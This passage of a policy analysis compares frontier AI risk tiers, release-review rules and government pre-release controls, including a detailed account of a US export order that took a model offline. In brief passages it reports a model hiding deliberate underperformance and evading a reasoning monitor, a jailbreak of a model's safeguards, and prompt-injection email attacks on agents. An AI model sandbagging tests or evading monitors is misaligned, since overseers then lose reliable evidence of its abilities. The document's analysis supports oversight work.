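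The other categories are less developed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and the newer framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release. The newer framework's tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. Tier 2 includes the ability to reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Astra came at least close to this when testers told it to hide deliberate underperformance. The Preparedness Framework lists such evasion as a research subject, with no High or Critical level, but requires the safeguards on High and Critical models to withstand it.

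The EU code of practice, in a passage that METR quotes, tells developers to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. The table that OpenAI published in May 2026 has no such tier for Astra in cyberattack, because tier 3 has almost the same wording as OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra has reached. On a plain reading of the code, OpenAI needs to add a higher tier.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from an older scale because they had played no part in its decisions. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that these levels helped people think about how capabilities differed between models. OpenAI is right that a level with no consequences doesn't protect anyone. But a lower level can warn outsiders that a model is partway to a dangerous level, which they can't learn from a rating of "not High".

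### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic used to have the clearest risk tiers. Its first policy matched levels of capability to packages of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), as GovAI explains. Version 2.2, which METR's comparison covers, had two capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. It reached the higher one if it could substantially increase what a moderately resourced state programme could do. Anthropic could release a model under its lighter ASL-2 standard if the model was far from these thresholds, and under the stricter ASL-3 standard if it had crossed one.

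Version 3.0 mentions the safety levels only in an appendix of notes, but their old descriptions remain in use. The question Anthropic could not settle about Mythos 5.1's help with weapons was almost the same as the description of the lower of its two former levels. A yes used to require a fixed set of safeguards, but now it is one factor in a broader judgement about risk. Anthropic now promises a delay only if a model can automate AI research.

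Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR included in a December 2025 comparison, each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The levels are grouped into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has no tiers. A model reaches its level for weapons of mass destruction if it could help people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

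DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its damage, so DeepMind has to estimate how many people would try and how far they would get. OpenAI's High level depends on whether a beginner gets meaningful help. A model that is useless to beginners but very useful to a trained biologist with little money might cross DeepMind's level and stay below OpenAI's High, so a "high risk" rating at one company can't be assumed to mean the same thing at another.

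### When an earlier review is enough

Developers would waste a lot of effort if they had to repeat every test for a model that is plainly weaker than one they have already assessed. The EU code deals with this in its provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer". The developer picks a reference model, which must normally have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and which the developer must know well enough to make a fair comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

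1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On suitable lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. Small gains that don't materially raise the risk are allowed.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it would expect to raise the risk.

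The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for biology but not for cyberattack. The developer must also leave a margin for uncertainty. If a model qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation the code otherwise calls for, but still has to identify the model's risks and run the benchmarks.

Qualifying also reduces the need for later updates. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report it writes for the EU on each of its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, if its capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. It promises to reassess the risks and update the report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting them no longer holds. Further training, riskier uses or a serious incident could undermine that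 case.

Anthropic's proposal has a shorter rule. A company would have to publish a new system card if a model is "materially more capable" than any covered model it has deployed before, or if it is deploying the model under "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. The comparison covers biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research, and a change in any one of them is enough.

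The clause on safeguards is the best part of this rule because it covers companies that loosen their protections without changing the model. The rule's two weaknesses are that it applies only to models "for general access" and that the company decides what counts as material. The proposal is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary calls for a card whenever a developer adds a major new capability, but the detailed provision does not mention this.

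### One model, five releases

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the first section, is a new flagship trained with 3 × 10^25 operations by a company that exceeds every size threshold. It reaches the High level for cyberattack and is materially more capable than anything the company has released before. The company reviews it in full and releases it. Four more releases follow:

- Heron Mini is a smaller model distilled from Heron with 2 × 10^24 operations. It has the same safeguards and scores lower on every dangerous-capability test.
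- Heron Agent is Heron with a browser, a command line and permission to work for days.
- Heron Defender refuses fewer hacking requests, and only vetted security teams can use it.
- Heron Open is Heron's weights, free for anyone to download.

| Release | Compute above 10^25 | Preparedness Framework | EU code: lighter treatment? | June 2026 proposal: new card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Covered | Full review | No | Yes, more capable |
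| Heron Mini | Below the line | Heron's reports probably suffice | Yes | No |
| Heron Agent | No new trigger | Review if Heron's reports no longer fit | No, if the tools raise the risk | Unclear |
| Heron Defender | No new trigger | Review unless Heron's reports cover vetted access | Not for cyberattack | No, not general access |
| Heron Open | No new trigger | Review | No | Yes, weaker safeguards |

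The rules give the same result for the flagship and roughly the same result for Heron Mini. But the compute rule's result for Mini depends on a doubtful method of counting, since Mini was trained using a model that took fifteen times as many operations to train.

OpenAI faced a similar case with GPT-6 Luna, the successor to the cheapest model in its previous family. It had treated all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High for cyberattack and biology (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI treated GPT-6 Luna as High too, although Luna passed the indicative threshold on only two of four biology tests. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not at the Critical level. This shortcut is reasonable, but a less capable model can still score higher on some tests. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better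 than the more capable Astra on two of the four Critical tests, though the gaps were tiny and may be noise.

Heron Agent is harder, because the model itself has not changed. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent from the same family as its o3 model, with a browser and a terminal for running code. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the launch as High for biology and chemistry. In September 2026, it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, a third of them attacks meant to make the agents leak private information or divert payments, and recorded no successful attacks. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its policies in response. A rule based on compute would not have required any of this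 work.

The rules differ most on Heron Defender. The June proposal requires no new card for it, however few requests it refuses, because the public can't use it. Vetting is itself a safeguard, which supports this exemption, but thieves can take over a vetted account, and an employee of a vetted company can misuse one. What users get with vetted access can also differ greatly from what they get without it, as it did when Astra wrote exploits. Anthropic's own practice is stricter than its proposal, since it covered the vetted-access Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 in one system card.

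Heron Open is the release that nobody can undo, and the compute rule does not address it. OpenAI lists publishing weights among the changes that can require a new review. It also says testers should fine-tune an open-weight model before judging its capabilities, since attackers will be able to do the same.

Compute is a sensible way to decide which developers to watch but a poor way to decide which releases to review, because it picks out Heron but doesn't reflect any later change to the tools, safeguards and access. Anthropic's proposal already uses compute to decide which developers to watch and has a separate rule for releases. Extending that rule to vetted access would close its largest gap.

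### Splitting a large change into small ones

Suppose a company must review any model that scores at least 20% higher than its previous release. After one review, it releases five updates, each scoring 8% higher than the one before. None of them triggers a review, yet the fifth scores 47% higher than the last model reviewed. If the rule compared each update with the last reviewed model instead, the third would trigger a review because it scores 26% higher. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid review, since frequent small releases are a normal way to develop software.

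Anthropic's proposal could let small gains add up without a full review, because it compares a new model with any the company has previously deployed, including models that never had a card of their own. The proposed six-monthly risk reports would reduce this problem, since each would have to discuss material changes in capability since the last. The EU code is less vulnerable, because a model that got lighter treatment has not been through the full process and so generally can't serve as the reference for the next one. OpenAI's rule for updates mentions only "unexpectedly" large gains, so it would not cover a steady, expected climb. Its general test would still cover an update that had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

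OpenAI's recent releases show how quickly small steps accumulate. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two versions before it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published seven safety documents or appendices on GPT-6 models in eleven weeks. The Astra card came first, followed by one appendix on Sol and Luna and another on dots. Then came *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on updated versions of those models; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra; and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-science model. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

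These were substantive. The Rosalind addendum, for example, covers the same four Critical biology tests as Astra's card. But a reader has to combine several documents to work out how much the models have changed since the last full review. A developer could fix this by stating in each document which model was last fully reviewed and how much has changed in total since then.

### What a test score can prove

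OpenAI says that failing some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. This is because the tests measure stand-ins for the real danger. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A model that answers them well may still be unable to, because the beginner also has to obtain materials and do the physical work.

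High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. When OpenAI built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra's success rate fell to 31.5%, still well above GPT-6 Sol's, which was at most 5.5%.

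It is also hard to show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI holds that a round of testing gives only a lower bound on ability. If so, testing can't strictly rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, the score was well below the threshold, and the testers had reason to believe that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. They have less reason to believe this about Astra, because it can hide deliberate underperformance.

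Tests therefore can't settle many cases, and the rule for those cases matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, as in its August announcement about Astra. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under the weaker rules for almost four more weeks. But as models improve and fewer tests can rule anything out, the cautious default will put more releases in the top tiers, including some that don't belong there.

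### Thresholds that go out of date

A compute threshold misses more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 10^24 in two years, putting an equally dangerous model far below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover many harmless models from companies that train inefficiently.

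Capability thresholds don't decay in this way, but a developer can rewrite its own. The temptation is greatest when a model is about to cross one and a launch depends on it. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical level. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It did not change the threshold for Astra, although the timing invites suspicion. Two weeks later, it judged the model by the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025.

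Anthropic's February 2026 revision drew more criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the revision broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is better than quietly reinterpreting the old text, but that didn't help the people who had trusted the old text.

Outsiders may also hear of a change only after it has affected a release. OpenAI publishes material updates to its governance framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making them. In principle, it could redefine a tier, release a model under the new definition and explain the change afterwards.

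A developer sometimes has good reasons to replace a threshold or a test. It can report the results under both the old and new versions to show that the change did not decide the outcome. OpenAI did this when it retired two biology tests it had used to look for Critical capability. In one, some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI still published Astra's scores, which were 0% against a threshold of 30% on one test and about 11% against a threshold of 90% on the other. Astra would therefore have stayed below Critical for biology under the old tests as well as the new ones.

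## What governments ask for before release, and whether they can stop it

Few governments have openly claimed the power to overrule a company's decision to release a model. China requires companies to get approval before offering a model to the public. The European Union lets companies release first but can order a model off the market. California requires companies to publish a report by release day. The US federal government officially only asks for access, but in June 2026 it forced two of the world's most capable models offline within a day.

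| Rule | What the developer provides | When | To whom | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to models, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | CAISI | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | US agencies | Not under the order itself |
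| California | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Report by release day | The public | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | The public and a state office | No |
| European Union | A notification, then a report on the model's risks | Notification within two weeks of the compute threshold; report by release | The Commission's AI Office | Not in advance, but it can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
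| China | A security assessment, with test questions and details of training data | Before public launch | Provincial and national internet regulators | Yes |

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The oldest part of the US system is the pair of agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Both companies have since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI access to unreleased models. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Developers sometimes supply a version with reduced safeguards. SecureWorld concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, though its list does not include Meta.

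CAISI can tell a developer about a weakness but cannot make the developer fix it, and it has no permanent basis in law. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment. Its independence is also in doubt, as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

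The public learns little from this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing results. Outsiders therefore mostly depend on what the developer chooses to put in its system card.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build two things.

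One was a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is above it, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" get the model early.

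The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can be much later. If Heron's developer plans to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could get it as early as 1 September, two months before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered access for three days would still be within its terms.

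The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the period may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing funds.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the order as explicitly barring mandatory licensing, which is slightly stronger than the text. The clause prevents officials from citing that section as authority for a licence requirement, but they could still find authority elsewhere. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

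### The framework nobody has published

The agencies met their deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The next day, officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The framework's known contents come from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a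 Chinese business news report on the meeting, officials said they would not test open-weight models for the time being. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the framework was. The White House had not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with the companies.

Exempting open-weight models is odd, since a government worried about irreversible mistakes would review them first. The exemption makes more sense if the best open models are well behind the best closed ones, because reviewing the closed ones then gives early warning of capabilities that will soon be freely available. That lead may be short, though. Many of the best open models are also Chinese, and a voluntary American framework would have little influence over their developers even without the exemption.

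Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would give the details only to selected companies. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. As of early December 2026, no public version or announced revision was known.

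### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a company to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

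Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Few other rules anywhere cover a model before its release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under California's law, no state official reads the report before release or can block a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have a stronger effect. A company that publicly promises safeguards and then skips them breaks the law. But a company can legally release a dangerous model if it describes the danger honestly and follows its own framework.

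New York nearly went further. In June 2025, legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

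### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission long before release, within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk or of the developer learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

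The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, by the time they put the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In some cases a company can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

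The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. If the report arrives on release day, the Commission can use it only to decide whether to act after the release.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court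 of Justice.

These powers come closest to the statutory process that Anthropic wanted in the United States, but they are deliberately slow. The Commission might need weeks to evaluate a model, and it may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If a developer published dangerous weights, an order to withdraw them would come too late to matter.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover general chatbots. Companies that build or use models without offering them to the mainland public are exempt, even if they serve customers abroad.

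In practice, a company in China needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch, although the process is officially a filing. The company applies to the provincial internet regulator, which checks the documents, may test the model, and passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter registration.

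The national technical standard shows what the authorities look for. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give an acceptable answer to at least 90% of those the company samples. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions from a separate bank of at least 500 that it ought to refuse. A third bank holds questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. This last rule is sensible because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

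The questions are mostly about political content, discrimination, and other illegal or harmful output, so they would reveal little about whether a model could find unknown flaws in a power grid's software. Of the four, China has the strongest power to stop a launch, and it uses that power mainly against dangers other than the ones American and European testers worry about most.

Nobody outside the regulator can say reliably how long approval takes, because the authorities publish lists of accepted services with the dates of acceptance but not the dates of application. Lawyers and consultants commonly say it takes several months, which cannot be checked against official figures. In the best-known early case, Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to selected users in March 2023 and opened it to the public more than five months later, on 31 August. The rules had been in force for only the last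 16 days of that period, so the case is of limited use in estimating how long approval takes.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic cooperated with the US government before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The company wrote that government testers, UK AISI and private firms had attacked Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and officials had not objected.

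Relations were nonetheless poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic and officials were also in dispute over who could use Mythos, a model the company had given to selected organisations in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

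Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and felt they had proof, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

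The two sides describe 12 June differently. Officials say they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and fix the flaw with the government's help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat.

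In the letter that arrived just after five, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals either model without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that could reach foreign military intelligence. The order would last until another letter changed it.

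Lutnick's order covered foreign users, not all users. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by ten that evening it had cut off everyone.

#### What each side said

Officials blamed the company's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. There may have been another reason for the controls. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026) that officials suspected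 a China-linked group had got into Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said it didn't need to.

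Anthropic later tested its claim that other public models could find the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they argued had taken the best tools away from defenders.

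Anthropic has made the stronger public case on the technical point. It named the models it compared, outside experts who could judge the matter mostly agreed, and the government has published no assessment of its own. But Anthropic's tests do not address the suspicion about China, because a group that had obtained Mythos would not need to get past Fable's safeguards. If that suspicion drove the decision, the public argument only partly addressed the reason for it.

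#### How it ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while Fable stayed offline. This makes sense under an export rule, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were. It would seem backwards if the danger lay in what the model could do, because Mythos has the weaker safeguards.

The government withdrew the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government shut the model down, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

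In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their research, and tell them about serious jailbreaks. Bove called the result a fragile truce. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of approval.

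### How a voluntary system can stop a model

The government stopped Fable with a legal power separate from the voluntary arrangements. Anthropic had taken part in those arrangements, and the framework meant to organise them did not exist yet. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer now has to take this legal power into account.

When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. An administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by Gao, calls this a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national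 security risk.

In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to Gao. No export order was reported. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a staged release, but it had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight, which probably made it more willing to agree.

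The government's power to stop a release has limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The laws it cites were not written for publicly available systems that people use over the internet, and courts have treated published code as protected speech. US export rules also generally exempt public technology, so they do little to restrict weights that anyone can download. The order halted Fable everywhere only because Anthropic couldn't separate its customers by citizenship, so a developer that could do so might keep serving Americans.

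Still, the power's main attraction for a government is its speed. The EU would have had to ask questions and hear the developer first. But Lutnick didn't have to publish evidence, set a standard for lifting the order or offer an appeal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is in some ways worse than a formal one, since a formal regulator has to give reasons that others can dispute. Sexton, who wants mandatory testing before release, agrees with much of this criticism and doubts that officials would have treated a similar report about an OpenAI model the same way.

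Cato wants Congress to set narrow limits on what the executive may do, while Sexton wants a law that keeps a model off the market if it fails its review. Either would be better than the current situation because developers could learn the rules in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order after a warning from a licensed private verifier. But as Sexton points out, it would not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

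### Who gains from secret criteria

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours companies that have read the framework, because they can plan their tests and launch dates around it while others must guess. The White House showed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Semafor noted that companies that haven't seen it could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

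The disadvantage is probably greatest for a start-up with a closed model near the frontier. It may be covered without knowing it, has no regular contact with the NSA, and could not survive a suspension as easily as a trillion-dollar company. Open-weight developers lose less as long as the exemption lasts, but they have only second-hand reports that it exists and no promise that it will continue. Large companies don't benefit in every way either. Anthropic lost Fable even though it was among the best-connected developers in Washington at the time.

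The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. The order gives no reason for classifying it, but the test may use real vulnerabilities in systems that the government wants to protect, or reveal which attacks the NSA considers hard. A hostile state could also use a published threshold to judge how close a model it had stolen or built was to being useful. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, or stop just short of the threshold.

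*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and its thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Keeping the test questions secret does not justify withholding the rest. The White House could still publish who may apply, what they must hand over, how quickly officials will answer, and how a developer can dispute the result.

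## Who the outside reviewers are and how independent they can be

A developer can truthfully say that independent experts tested its model even if it chose and paid the experts, decided what they saw and approved what they wrote. Six narrower questions are more useful for judging a reviewer than asking whether the reviewer is independent, and outsiders can often answer them from budgets, contracts, staff biographies and published reports.

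1. Who pays it? A firm that lives on developers' fees risks losing a customer whenever it is strict. Ethics review has a similar problem with commercial IRBs, which charge for their reviews.
2. Who chooses it? A developer that can pick someone else next time has some hold over this reviewer, even if a foundation pays the bill.
3. What access does it get? Testers who see only the public version of a model learn how well its safeguards work, but much less about the capabilities behind them. They have to take the developer's word for the rest.
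4. May it publish without permission? If not, readers see only the findings that somebody else was willing to let out.
5. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next? People may hesitate to embarrass a former colleague or a future employer.
6. Who can overrule it? Somebody may have the power to rewrite its report, replace its director or ignore its conclusions.

### How four kinds of reviewer compare

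Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI are public bodies. Non-profit evaluators such as METR rely mostly on donations. Paid auditors are companies that developers hire to test a model or check their procedures. Federally funded research centres are organisations outside the civil service, some of them run by universities, that do long-term research for the US government. Using them to review frontier models is so far only a proposal. The scores below are rough judgements of each type of reviewer, and individual organisations may do better or worse.

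| | Government institutes | Non-profit evaluators | Paid auditors | Federally funded research centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Good: taxpayers | Fair: donors, with some help in kind from developers | Poor: the developer | Good: the government |
| Who chooses | Fair: the state creates them, but developers volunteer | Poor: the developer | Poor: the developer | Good: a government department |
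| Access | Fair: sometimes deep, but voluntary | Fair: varies by developer | Good, if a contract or law guarantees it | Unknown |
| Publishing | Poor at CAISI, fair at UK AISI | Fair: mostly free, within confidentiality terms | Poor: the client usually controls the report | Poor for classified work |
| Staff | Fair: many come from developers | Fair: many come from developers | Fair: few common rules | Probably good: limits on outside work |
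| Who can overrule | Poor: politicians | Good: nobody can rewrite its findings, though developers can ignore them | Poor: the client can replace it | Fair: the sponsoring department |

A company's own advisory group would score worse than any of these, since the executives it advises appoint and pay its members.

Government institutes take no fees from developers and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But developers do help them in kind. After the Fable 5 shutdown, for example, Anthropic promised computing power to government testers. This may be a sensible way to help an agency with little money, but part of the agency's work then depends on a company it examines.

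METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has less control over the terms of its access. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and said this was not true of its other published reports. The disclosure let readers allow for this condition, but they could not know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

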